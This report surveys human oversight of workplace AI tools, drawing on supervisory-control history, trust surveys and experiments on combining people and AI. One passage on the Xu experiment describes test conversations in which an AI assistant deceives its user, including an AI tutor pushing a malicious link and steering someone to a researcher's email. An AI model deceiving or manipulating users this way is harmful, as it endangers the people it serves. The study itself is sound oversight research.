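# Human oversight of AI tools at work and what the overseer's role requires

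## What overseeing an AI tool at work means

Human oversight of AI means that an organisation has deliberately assigned someone, the overseer, to monitor an AI tool and step in to reduce the harm it may do. A recruiter who checks an AI tool's scores before inviting candidates to interview is an overseer, and so is a security analyst who decides what to do with files that a screening tool has blocked. Neither needs to be a line manager. The role is spreading because, as Armstrong and Shah found in *Humans in the Loop* (2026), a study of more than twenty companies, generative AI moves workers from carrying out a task towards supervising it. An organisation that adopts such a tool has to decide how to divide the task between the tool and staff, and what the overseer needs to catch the tool's errors.

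### Origins in aviation and process plants

Engineers were studying this kind of job half a century ago under the name supervisory control. *Toward a General Model of Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1976) describes a person who divides attention among several displays and occasionally gives new instructions to a computer, which runs a physical process continuously. Its cases are aircraft, nuclear power stations, chemical plants and industrial robots. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) lists six functions for the supervisor: planning, giving the machine its commands (which Sheridan called teaching), monitoring how it carries them out, discovering when it fails or finishes, intervening in emergencies, and learning from experience. The supervisor has little to do in normal running. *Human Information Processing and Supervisory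 Control* (Moray, 1980) compares the work to a search, in which the supervisor scans many readings to confirm that each is within its tolerance. When one is not, the supervisor has to become an active controller again, like a pilot who goes back to stick and throttle after the autopilot fails.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, so people keep the hardest cases and lose the easy ones on which they used to practise. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching a machine may be out of practice by the time it fails, when the job calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge also cited studies in which even highly motivated people could keep effective visual attention for no more than about half an hour when watching a source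 where little happened. An automatic alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person. She drew her evidence from other people's studies of control rooms and flight decks, so it takes newer experiments to show how far each point holds in an office.

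### A working definition

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. The work is often distributed across an organisation, and it is effective to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. An organisation can check its own oversight against this definition. The preprint grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from fields including computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It responds in part to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which provides for people to oversee high-risk AI systems.

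"Deliberate" means that oversight is set up on purpose. A firm benefits if a colleague happens to notice a strange figure in an AI-written report, but it has no oversight until it names someone for the job, trains them and gives them a place in the organisation. "Distributed" means that several people may share the work. For example, an operator checks single outputs, a subject expert takes the borderline cases, and developers track the tool's behaviour over months. But when Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring example, they found that two designated overseers could each leave a problem to the other.

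Monitoring is ongoing observation against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Without a benchmark, the overseer has no basis for objecting to an output. Intervention can mean correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, passing a decision upwards or having the system retrained. To intervene, a person needs the understanding to recognise that something is wrong and the power to change it. Many nominal overseers probably lack that power. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed set-up can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

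Judging oversight by its results is the most demanding part of the definition. A log of thousands of approvals shows that somebody clicked a button, but a firm can infer little about harm from it unless it also knows how many errors passed through the queue and how much harm they would have caused. The framework itself has not yet been tested this way. Gaube and colleagues applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and it helped them sort out who was responsible for what, but they did not measure whether using it reduced harm.

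### Handover, error detection and synergy

Oversight can reduce harm in three ways, which Gaube and colleagues rank from least to most demanding. For example, an insurer might use an AI tool to sort incoming claims by type and urgency.

The first part of oversight is handover, when a clerk takes over a claim that the tool cannot classify, perhaps a handwritten letter. The clerk must already know enough about the case to continue safely, and that knowledge takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually run plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

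Detecting errors requires more of the clerk because no alert flags the problem. If the tool files an urgent injury claim as routine, the screen looks the same as any other, and the clerk has to notice the mistake and decide whether to reject the classification. Success depends on whether the error is detectable at all, whether this clerk can spot it, and whether the available remedy works.

At the level of synergy, the clerk corrects enough of the wrong classifications, and leaves enough of the right ones alone, that clerk and tool together sort claims better than either would alone. The clerk's own mistakes also count at this level. A clerk who reclassified every claim by hand would fix many of the tool's errors but might add as many new ones.

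Augmentation is a weaker result and easier to reach. It means that people with the tool do better than people without it, although the tool by itself might do better still. The two results are easy to confuse, and optimism about the stronger one is old. Sheridan's undated essay *Automation* held that some combination of people and machines is better than either alone, and Weiss's *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) opens with the same claim about AI. A manager should not assume the claim holds for a given task without measuring the performance of the people alone, the tool alone, and the two together.

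### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues also separate the task from the oversight that surrounds it, which they divide into at least three layers. They illustrate this with a hiring example in which applicants record video answers to interview questions. An AI system transcribes the answers and gives each applicant a fit score from 0 to 100, using a module that its developers trained on 1,000 earlier applicants. Poor audio causes transcription errors, which are more common when English is not the applicant's first language and can lower the score.

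Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. A hiring manager checks the audio quality and transcription error rate for one applicant and, if they look bad, ignores the score and assesses the applicant independently. Systemic oversight deals with patterns across many outputs, so a technician watches a dashboard for shifts in the scores of different groups of applicants, and can stop the module and warn the other overseers. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer judges whether the problems that colleagues report amount to unfair treatment, and can also stop the module and propose a fix.

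The layers have to report to each other because none can do another's work. A hiring manager looking at one bad transcript cannot tell that a whole group of applicants is losing points. The technician can see that pattern but doesn't know that one candidate had a broken microphone. Speed and volume put the most pressure on the first layer, and Gaube and colleagues list the risk that bad scores go undetected because there are many applicants and little time for each.

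The layers describe roles, and one person may hold several. The hiring manager in the example both uses the tool and oversees it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds a division by time, since people can oversee a system during its design, while it runs, or in a later inspection. The overseer of a running system is typically an expert in the subject, like the hiring manager, or someone with special training in detecting AI failures.

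### Six arrangements for sharing a task

An arrangement is the way people and an AI tool share a task. Paying supplier invoices can illustrate the six most important arrangements.

| Arrangement | How it works for invoices |
|---|---|
| People alone | A clerk checks every invoice and decides. There is no AI output. |
| AI alone | The tool pays or rejects every invoice. Nobody looks at individual cases. |
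| AI proposes, a person approves | The tool recommends payment or rejection. The clerk sees the recommendation and confirms or rejects it before any money moves. |
| A person judges first, then sees the AI | The clerk records a verdict. The tool's verdict then appears, and the clerk makes the final decision. |
| Division of labour | The tool matches amounts against purchase orders. The clerk judges whether the supplier did the work. |
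| AI acts, a person handles exceptions | The tool pays ordinary invoices by itself and sends the unusual ones to the clerk. |

The third and fourth rows differ only in order, but the order may matter a lot. A clerk who sees the recommendation first never forms a view independent of it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a strict form of the reverse order, in which the software hides the AI panel until the accountant has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100 percent. The paper leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance on the AI or makes the accountant hold more firmly to a wrong first answer.

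The last row differs from the third in what the person sees. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) distinguish delegation, in which people let the system act without knowing its output, from adoption, in which they look at a suggestion and decide how to use it. A clerk who approves recommendations makes an adoption decision on every invoice, while a clerk who handles exceptions has delegated all the ordinary invoices and will not normally come across a wrong payment among them.

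Division of labour differs from the rest because neither side merely checks the other. Each task goes to whichever does it best, person or machine, and engineers had drawn up lists for this purpose well before 1983. Bainbridge thought the method insufficient in 1983 because it ignored how person and machine would work together and how the person would stay skilled and motivated.

Weiss instead classifies human-AI work by how much autonomy and initiative each side has, and identifies four patterns: instruction, delegation, assistance and co-creation. The popular phrase "human in the loop" is less useful. In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) point out that it covers three radically different ways of working, with different consequences for performance and skill. A policy that promises only a human in the loop therefore leaves unclear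 who decides and what that person sees first.

"AI alone" can also include oversight. Nobody reviews individual invoices, but a technician can still track the monthly error rate and switch the tool off.

### Terms for errors, and an example

A tool that flags problems can make two kinds of error. A miss is a real problem that the tool fails to flag, and a false alarm is a harmless case that it flags. Both terms belong to signal detection theory, which deals with how people tell a signal from background noise. Gaube and colleagues apply the theory to the overseer, who gathers cues about the tool's behaviour until there is enough evidence to justify stepping in.

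An override is a person's decision to reject an AI output. An overseer can fail by accepting a wrong output or by overriding a correct one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated outputs without enough checking, even when available evidence contradicts them, leads to the first kind of failure. Other causes, such as missing information, lead to it too. If a clerk approves a wrong payment because nobody gave her access to the contract, a warning about automation bias would not have helped her.

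To illustrate these terms, suppose a firm uses an AI tool to screen the files its staff send outside the firm. In one week the tool screens 10,000 files, of which 200 contain restricted data, such as customer records that must stay inside the firm. The tool flags 190 of those 200, along with 294 harmless files, and lets the remaining 9,516 through.

| | Restricted data | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
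| Flagged | 190 | 294 (false alarms) | 484 |
| Let through | 10 (misses) | 9,506 | 9,516 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

An analyst overrides the tool correctly by releasing any of the 294 harmless files in the flagged pile, and mistakenly by releasing any of the 190 restricted ones. The other pile contains the 10 restricted files the tool missed, mixed in with 9,506 harmless files, and the tool's output doesn't show which they are.

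## What workers and managers say they trust AI to do

In spring 2024, Salesforce, which sells business software and AI products, and the polling firm YouGov surveyed nearly 6,000 full-time knowledge workers in nine countries about which tasks they would trust to people, to AI, or to both. Of those surveyed, 54% trusted people and AI to do most work tasks together, and 10% said they already trusted AI to operate autonomously. Leaders trusted AI to do 51% of their work, while rank-and-file workers trusted it to do 40%.

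Workers were most willing to trust AI alone with writing code, but only 15% did. They were most likely to trust people alone with being inclusive (47%), onboarding and training (46%), and keeping data safe (40%).

Salesforce presented the 40% of respondents who trusted humans alone to keep data safe as preferring human oversight, but that arrangement has no AI output to oversee. The announcement also omits the shares who would trust AI alone, or people and AI together. The other 60% chose one of those answers or had no opinion, so a combined arrangement may well have been more popular than people alone. The published figures therefore don't prove that workers want no AI involved in data security.

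A further 26% of respondents expected to trust autonomous AI in less than three years, which would bring the total to 36% by spring 2027. Later surveys used different questions, so they can't confirm or refute that forecast.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Connext Global (2026), a remote-staffing company, asked 1,000 American adults who use AI in their daily work what reliable AI looks like. 17% said it can run on its own, while 35% chose AI plus light review and another 35% chose AI plus dedicated oversight. It is unclear whether people were describing today's tools or an ideal. When asked about their daily experience, 4% said AI can usually run without much attention, so most of the 17% were probably not describing the tools they use.

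Survey results from Britain are similar. *UK employees want AI at work, but insist humans remain accountable* (ICS.AI, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 employees about important workplace decisions. Of these, 46% expected a human to sign off AI recommendations, 37% expected humans to make the final decision with support from AI, and 7% were comfortable with fully autonomous decisions. The two most popular answers overlap, because a person who signs off a recommendation is also making the final decision. An employer could not use them to decide whether to show the clerk the AI's verdict immediately or only after the clerk has recorded their own.

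Programmers have had more practice than most people with AI agents, which plan and take actions through other software. *Agents on a leash* (2026), from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports late-April responses from 1,100 developers and other professionals. Agent use at work had risen from 31% to 59% in a year. Even so, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60% block them from making unapproved system changes. These answers describe what people do with agents, so they are more informative than a general statement of trust.

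Worry about agents may be easing. The share of respondents who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier fell from 57% in Stack Overflow's annual survey, which collected over 49,000 responses (Stack Overflow, 2025), to 47% in a 2026 survey. For security, it fell from 56% to 44%. But *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 82% still had some concern about accuracy and 77% about security and data privacy. The two surveys may also have reached rather different people, since the share who use no AI at all was higher in 2026 (21% against 14%).

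*Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes a survey of more than 1,000 American workers by Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder. Of these workers, 97% start a work decision from their own judgment or that of a colleague or manager, and 72% would follow a coworker over an AI tool if the two disagreed. In urgent, high-stakes decisions, 7% relied most on AI, compared with 3% who turned to it first in ordinary ones, so the figures do not support O'Bannon's claim that workers "double down" on human judgment when the stakes rise.

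In one of the largest of these studies, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, the academics Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of the employees surveyed, 52% trusted AI at work. The team also asked how people and AI should share managerial decisions such as hiring, promotions and pay rises.

| Preferred share of the decision | Respondents |
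|---|---|
| People 100% | 14% |
| People 75%, AI 25% | 45% |
| People 50%, AI 50% | 29% |
| People 25%, AI 75% | 10% |
| AI 100% | 2% |

People held this preference before ChatGPT was released. In *A survey of over 17,000 people*, published by Route Fifty, members of the same team describe an earlier study in 17 countries. Its respondents also favoured a 75/25 or 50/50 human-AI split, and about half of employees were willing to trust AI at work. The percentages show how much influence people want to keep, but to apply them to a decision, a firm has to settle which parts people handle and which parts AI handles.

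Support for using AI alone ranges from 2% in the Melbourne study to 17% in Connext's. Much of that difference is probably because the surveys asked different questions, since people may be more cautious about AI in pay and promotion decisions than about AI in general. But in every survey that offered an arrangement shared between people and AI, it was the most popular choice, which is decent evidence of what staff will accept.

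### Why managers and staff disagree

Managers trust AI more than their staff do in every survey here that compares the two, but the gap varies widely. In the Salesforce survey it was 11 points. The widest gap is in WalkMe's *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026), a press release about a survey of 3,750 people at large companies in 14 countries. It found that 61% of executives trusted AI for "complex, business-critical decisions", compared with 9% of workers. It also found that 88% of executives were confident that employees had adequate tools, while 21% of workers agreed.

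A Salesforce survey of 2,132 knowledge workers in Australia and New Zealand falls in between. *Accountability top concern in AI agent workplace use* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 60% of non-managers and 34% of managers in the survey had concerns about trust and reliability. Some of the difference between the two surveys may reflect rank, because WalkMe compared office workers with senior leaders, while the Salesforce sample included no one above middle management.

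Several things could produce the gap, and none of these surveys tested them against each other.

Managers may benefit more from AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that 75% of managers reported greater efficiency from it, compared with 55% to 67% in other occupations. Managers may also see AI output after someone else has fixed it. In Connext's survey, 42% of users said they edit or fix AI output, and a director who reads the finished report does not see that work. This second explanation is a guess, but a firm could check it by showing managers unedited drafts.

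Staff may also expect to be blamed for AI's mistakes. Among non-managers in Australia and New Zealand, 59% were concerned about the lack of accountability for those mistakes, compared with 29% of managers. Staff may have more to lose as well, so those who doubt that AI should make important decisions may be thinking about losing their jobs as much as about accuracy. The earlier 17-country study found that managers were less concerned about AI's risks than other employees and more likely to believe that it will create jobs.

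Finally, workers and managers may have different tools and tasks in mind. *The AI Divide at Work* (Liebowitz, Ko and Eszes, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 62% of employers had introduced AI to support initial research, while 63% of employees said they mainly used it to double-check their work. It cites another survey in which 72% of employers, but only 53% of workers, considered staff at least adequately trained. An executive picturing a trained analyst with a research tool and a clerk picturing herself alone with a chatbot could give opposite answers without disagreeing about any particular system.

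The people closest to the work are not necessarily right about AI. A third of the workers in WalkMe's survey had not used it, so their distrust cannot come from correcting its errors. The views of managers and staff still matter, because managers usually choose the oversight arrangement and staff have to do the checking. A manager who thinks the tool is nearly always right will probably allow too little time for review, and staff who think it is nearly always wrong may override it when they should not.

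### How to judge a sponsored survey

Companies with a commercial interest in the results paid for most of these surveys. That can influence which questions the companies include and which answers they put in the headline, though it doesn't make the numbers false.

| Survey | What the sponsor does | Who answered | What they answered about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Sells business software and AI | Nearly 6,000 knowledge workers | Trust, by task |
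| Connext Global | Sells remote staffing | 1,000 US users of AI at work | Meaning of "reliable", errors they remember |
| ICS.AI | Sells AI to public bodies | 2,000 UK employees | Who should decide |
| Stack Overflow | Runs a site for programmers | 1,100 developers and others | What they let agents do, and their worries |
| Resume Now, reported by O'Bannon | Sells an AI résumé builder | Over 1,000 US workers | Whose judgment they turn to |
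| WalkMe | Sells software that helps staff use AI and other tools | 1,700 senior leaders, 2,050 workers | Trust in AI for important decisions |
| Gillespie and colleagues | KPMG, an audit and consulting firm, part-funded the university team | Over 48,000 people | Trust, preferred split, their own conduct |

Some of these results suit the companies that sponsored the surveys. Connext supplies staff to other businesses, so it benefits from a finding that AI needs dedicated oversight. WalkMe's chief executive said that the problem "is not AI's capability" but the human side, which WalkMe sells help with. TechFinitive's *AI trust gap* argues from the same survey that employees avoid AI because of how well or badly it works. Salesforce would presumably like to find that workers want more AI, and Connext that they want more people. Both found that most respondents favour combining the two, and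 that result is more believable because the sponsors' interests differ.

The sample matters as much as the sponsor. Connext surveyed only people who use AI in their daily work, but its headline attributes the 17% to "U.S. adults", and HR Dive repeated that wording before giving the correct sample further down. A quarter of Resume Now's respondents don't use AI at work. Stack Overflow recruited through an open invitation, *Human input needed* (2026), on its blog, and programmers who volunteer for a survey about agents may have stronger views than those who don't. ICS.AI's press release doesn't name a polling firm or give the dates of the survey.

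Readers can sometimes infer who was sampled from a survey's published figures. In the Australasian survey, 40% of all respondents had concerns about trust and reliability, compared with 34% of managers and 60% of non-managers. If all three figures come from the same question, roughly three in four respondents were managers. The overall figure would then mostly reflect managers' opinions, although the survey was presented as one of knowledge workers.

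Finally, readers should check whether a survey asked about trust, preference or observed error. Trust is a willingness to rely on something. Someone could have that and still prefer to organise work differently, for example by having a person approve every dismissal even if the AI never made a mistake. Reports of observed error come closest to evidence about a tool's quality. Headlines often blur these together. WalkMe found that 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools and done a task by hand at least once in the past 30 days, which would include someone who used AI every day and skipped it once. Fortune (2026) cited that figure in an article about a large and growing share of workers who had stopped using AI altogether.

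ADTmag (2026) gives two figures for the share of developers who trust AI's accuracy, 33% and 29%, both from Stack Overflow's 2025 survey. Anyone citing either figure should first check the exact question and who was asked it.

What people say about oversight can also differ from what they do. *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (Trade and Industry Development, 2026) reports an earlier Resume Now survey in which 35% of workers said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. Two in three employees told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. These figures are likely to be underestimates, since people are often reluctant to admit to careless work.

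### Does more human involvement raise trust?

Salesforce concluded that workers need human involvement to trust AI, because 63% of its respondents said that more human involvement would build their trust. But respondents were predicting their own reactions, and almost as many (62%) said the same about training. People rarely turn down a safeguard when a survey offers one. In the 17-country study, an average of 97% rated each listed principle and practice as important for their trust in AI. When agreement is that high, it is impossible to tell from the answers which safeguards make a difference.

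None of these surveys tested whether human review increases trust. A proper test would give similar groups of staff the same tool with different amounts of human review and compare their trust before and after. The claim is plausible, but Salesforce's 63% figure is evidence only that workers like the idea.

Gillespie and colleagues found that employees who trusted AI more tended to engage with it less critically, other things being equal (a model coefficient of −0.24). Critical engagement here means habits such as verifying AI output and considering the tool's limitations before acting on it. Knowledge of AI and skill in using it had the strongest positive link with critical engagement (0.41). Governance, which in this study included regular monitoring and having people accountable for the AI, had a weak positive link (0.11).

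These associations come from answers collected at one point in time, so they don't establish cause. Trust may make people careless, as the Melbourne team suggests, but people who check carefully may also find more errors and so lose trust. Either way, an employer should not treat rising trust as a sign that oversight is working. Adding a reviewer may even reduce checking if each person leaves problems to the other, as in the hiring example in the previous section.

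### Why none of these surveys measures reliability

Measuring how reliable an arrangement is requires comparing its decisions with the right answers, but every survey here relied on what respondents believed or remembered. Connext came closest when it asked how often AI is right without fixes, and only 37% said most of the time. But users can only report the errors they noticed, and a "fix" could mean correcting a false figure or rewording a clumsy sentence. The respondents also used different tools for different jobs, so the 37% doesn't measure any particular tool's accuracy.

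The file-screening example from the previous section shows that trust in a tool can be a poor measure of its reliability. About six in ten of the tool's alerts were false alarms, so an analyst who reviews them all week might well say in a survey that the tool is unreliable, even though it caught 190 of the 200 restricted files. If the firm replaced it with a tool that flagged only 100 files, all restricted, the analyst would see no false alarms and would probably trust the new tool more, although it would let 100 restricted files leave the firm instead of 10.

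The same problem affects opinions about people. The workers who trusted people alone to keep data safe may have been right, but Salesforce did not ask how often people send the wrong file. Colleagues' mistakes, like a tool's misses, can go unnoticed, and a fair comparison requires counting both on the same files.

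## What experiments show about AI alone, people alone and the two together

Unlike the surveys, experiments can measure how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together do on tasks with known answers. One team has published two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI that was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI. Both report results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). This puts accuracy, speed and quality ratings on one scale so that researchers can pool them. Zero means no difference, a positive value means people with AI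 did better, and by convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone (augmentation) | +0.64, from 370 effects | +0.53, from 1,955 effects |
| The better of people alone and AI alone (synergy) | −0.23, from 370 effects | −0.35, from 171 effects |

On average, then, people did clearly better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people using the AI 69%. A company that compared only its staff with and without the tool would see a gain of 14 percentage points, but would not notice that the tool alone would have scored 4 points higher.

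Most research makes only that first comparison. Just 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 analysis also measured the AI alone, and those may differ from the rest. The margins of error on the two synergy figures overlap (−0.39 to −0.07 in 2024, −0.52 to −0.18 in 2026), so the figures don't show that combinations have got worse. The two analyses share almost no studies, so finding the same pattern in both is good evidence that it isn't limited to older AI.

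### Who is better at the task to begin with

In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were the stronger party (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). A companion experiment to the hotel-review test asked people to classify photographs of birds, using the same interface and an equally accurate AI. People alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

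Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In over 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results depended heavily on that judgment. The explanation fits both examples, although the meta-analysis didn't test it.

The AI alone did better than people alone in 249 of the 370 comparisons. The average of −0.23 therefore partly reflects which tasks researchers chose, and more tasks like the bird photographs would have raised it. A manager will learn more from finding out whether the AI or people are better at the task in question than from the average.

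In the 2026 analysis, AI improved people's performance most when it was better than they were. This is compatible with the 2024 result, because a strong tool can help a weak performer a great deal and still do better alone. A strong tool doesn't always help, though. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians using GPT-4 had a median diagnostic-reasoning score of 76%, against 74% for physicians without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

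Whether people or AI perform better can also vary between tasks in the same job. Margondai and colleagues review a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster on work that suited the AI. On a task just beyond the AI's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than consultants without it. People may not notice such a loss. In a trial by Becker and colleagues, 16 experienced programmers were 19% slower when they could use early-2025 AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

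### Decisions, creative work and division of labour

Results in the 2024 analysis also depended on the kind of task. On decision tasks, where people choose from a set of options or give a number, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). On creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they did slightly better (+0.19), though with only 34 effects the true average could be zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

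Vaccaro and colleagues think this may be because creative work includes routine parts that the AI can take over. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers. Overseers mostly do decision tasks, such as paying or rejecting an invoice and releasing or blocking a file. In the 2026 analysis, however, the AI's lead over people was also wider on decision tasks, so it is hard to separate the effect of the task from that of relative ability.

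Division of labour between people and AI was associated with better results in 2026, measured against both people alone (p = 0.005) and the better of the two working alone (p = 0.031). The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were none. The team tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so some will look significant by chance. The second result in particular is therefore weak evidence.

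The 2024 analysis contained only three experiments with a division of labour, but they show how much the label covers:

- Lee and colleagues had physical therapists review an analysis of each patient and give the AI feedback on particular features, after which the AI made the assessment. Accuracy was 93%, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone.
- Hemmer and colleagues built an AI that classified the images on which it expected to be more confident than a person, and passed on the rest. The pair scored 84%, the person alone 67% and the AI alone 75%.
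- Lai and colleagues had an AI draft summaries for people to edit. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, which was better than the AI's own (4.7) but worse than those people wrote by themselves (5.8).

Only the therapists and their AI did clearly different parts of one task. Hemmer's system divided the images between the AI and people, much as a firm sends unusual invoices to a clerk, and the work of Lai's editors was close to approving a proposal. A firm that wants to divide a task still has to find a suitable split.

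### How far to trust the averages

The experiments' results varied far more than chance would explain. In the 2026 analysis, about 93% of the variation reflected real differences between effects, which came from differences in tasks, people, tools and measures, so the average effect is a poor forecast for any one workplace.

The comparisons between kinds of experiment are even weaker evidence. Experiments that divided the work between people and AI may also have had better software or more skilled participants, and the team describes these analyses as exploratory. At least one finding has already changed. Explaining the AI's output to people made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but it was associated with larger gains over people alone in the 2026 analysis.

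Augmentation may be smaller than it looks, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. This pattern can appear when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. When the team removed outlying experiments from the 2026 data, augmentation fell from 0.53 to 0.45 but stayed positive, and synergy moved from −0.35 to −0.20 but stayed negative.

AI agents also did nearly all the work for the 2026 analysis. They screened 15,495 records, chose the 420 papers and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each of three stages, which they call a sanity check. A second agent, built on another company's model, found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in its own sample of 30 papers, but with a sample that small, as many as one paper in ten could still have such errors.

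Few of the experiments resemble ordinary work. In the 2024 analysis, 164 of the 370 effects came from crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online. In the 2026 analysis, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants. Neither analysis establishes what happens over months of use, when a clerk may learn where a tool tends to fail or may stop checking for mistakes.

### Sending people the cases the AI is unsure about

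If people add most where they are stronger than the AI, one plan is to let the AI handle the cases it is confident about and send the rest to people. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this plan with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and about 420 people recruited online. The questions covered facts, long documents, expert science, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user.

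On 952 test questions, the AI alone was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer from people was right 49.9%. The best rule for choosing between them by confidence scored 69.3%, but the study was far too small to show that this 0.4-point gain was real. No such rule could have gained much, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

The team then tested two kinds of help on 122 questions for which the AI had low confidence. Some participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. For others, the AI broke the question into subtasks (about nine on average), gave the participant the ones for which it had low confidence to answer, and combined the results into a final answer.

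| | AI was right (46 questions) | AI was wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without this help | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| People shown the top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| People given subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 37.7% |

Seeing two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could easily be chance, and participants still adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time. So seeing two answers helped least on the questions where an overseer would be most useful, though the margins of error on the two gains overlap and the difference is less certain than it looks in the table. The overall lead over the AI alone was about two answers in 366.

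Delegating subtasks avoided the asymmetry, but mainly because people's scores stayed close to their unaided score in both columns. It seemed to help when a question could be split into separate facts to look up, raising the score on one set of such questions from 9 to 11 out of 20. It failed on every deception question. In one conversation, an AI tutor discussing gardening tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The AI that wrote the subtasks produced ten about gardening, and none of them was to check whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

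Someone who always knew whether to believe the AI or the majority of unaided people would have scored 53.3% on these questions, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone. Much of the possible improvement therefore depends on recognising when the AI is wrong. Experts might do this better than the lay participants did, and a different model might make different mistakes.

### Rare, severe errors and accountability

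A defender of human oversight could reply that average accuracy is the wrong test. An overseer's job is to prevent rare disasters and be accountable for the outcome, which may justify losing a few points of accuracy.

The objection is right about averages. In the earlier file-screening example, the tool was right about 9,696 of 10,000 files, or about 97%. A tool that never flagged anything would have been right about 98%, but it would have let all 200 restricted files leave the firm. Accuracy counts a needless alert and a leaked customer list as equal mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this. Where rare errors have extremely serious consequences, as in radiology or bail decisions, they think it may be worth including people even if the AI is more accurate on average, and they suggest measures that weight errors by how serious they are.

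But they add the condition that people must be able to reduce the number of those errors. An overseer who is mediocre at catching ordinary mistakes may be good at catching severe ones, perhaps because some of them look absurd to a person. Neither average accuracy nor the severity of the errors can show whether this is true.

The deception questions in the experiment by Xu and colleagues offer a partial test, since missing a deceptive assistant could do serious harm. Unaided people scored about the same as the AI on one of the three sets (83% against 82%) and worse on the other two (42% against 58%, and 73% against 82%). But people and the AI made different mistakes, which is a reason to have both look at such cases. In the set where they scored about the same, people caught social manipulation, such as steering a user towards finding a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical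 threats such as disguised links. The AI's confidence on the deception questions distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones only about as well as chance, which is a reason not to send people only the cases where it is unsure.

To show that an overseer prevents severe errors, an organisation would have to count the severe errors that get through with and without the overseer on the same cases, and those the overseer adds by overriding correct outputs. It could then weigh the harm prevented against the cost of review. An ordinary trial is usually too small for this. If a severe error occurs once in 5,000 cases, a trial of 500 will probably contain none. Margondai and colleagues recommend adding known errors to the queue and measuring the share that overseers detect, and they want rules on oversight to require a measured detection rate. They cite Green's 2022 survey of 41 policies that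 require human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that people largely cannot do what the policies require, and that such policies can create a false sense of security.

Accountability has to be judged on different evidence, because accuracy scores don't show who should answer for a decision. A rejected job applicant may reasonably want someone who can explain the decision and reverse it, even if that person makes as many mistakes as the tool. But a person can be answerable without approving every output, for example by monitoring a tool that runs by itself and hearing complaints about it. The relevant evidence is whether the accountable person had the information, time and authority to change the outcome, and how often complaints led to corrections.

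## How to test which arrangement works best for a task

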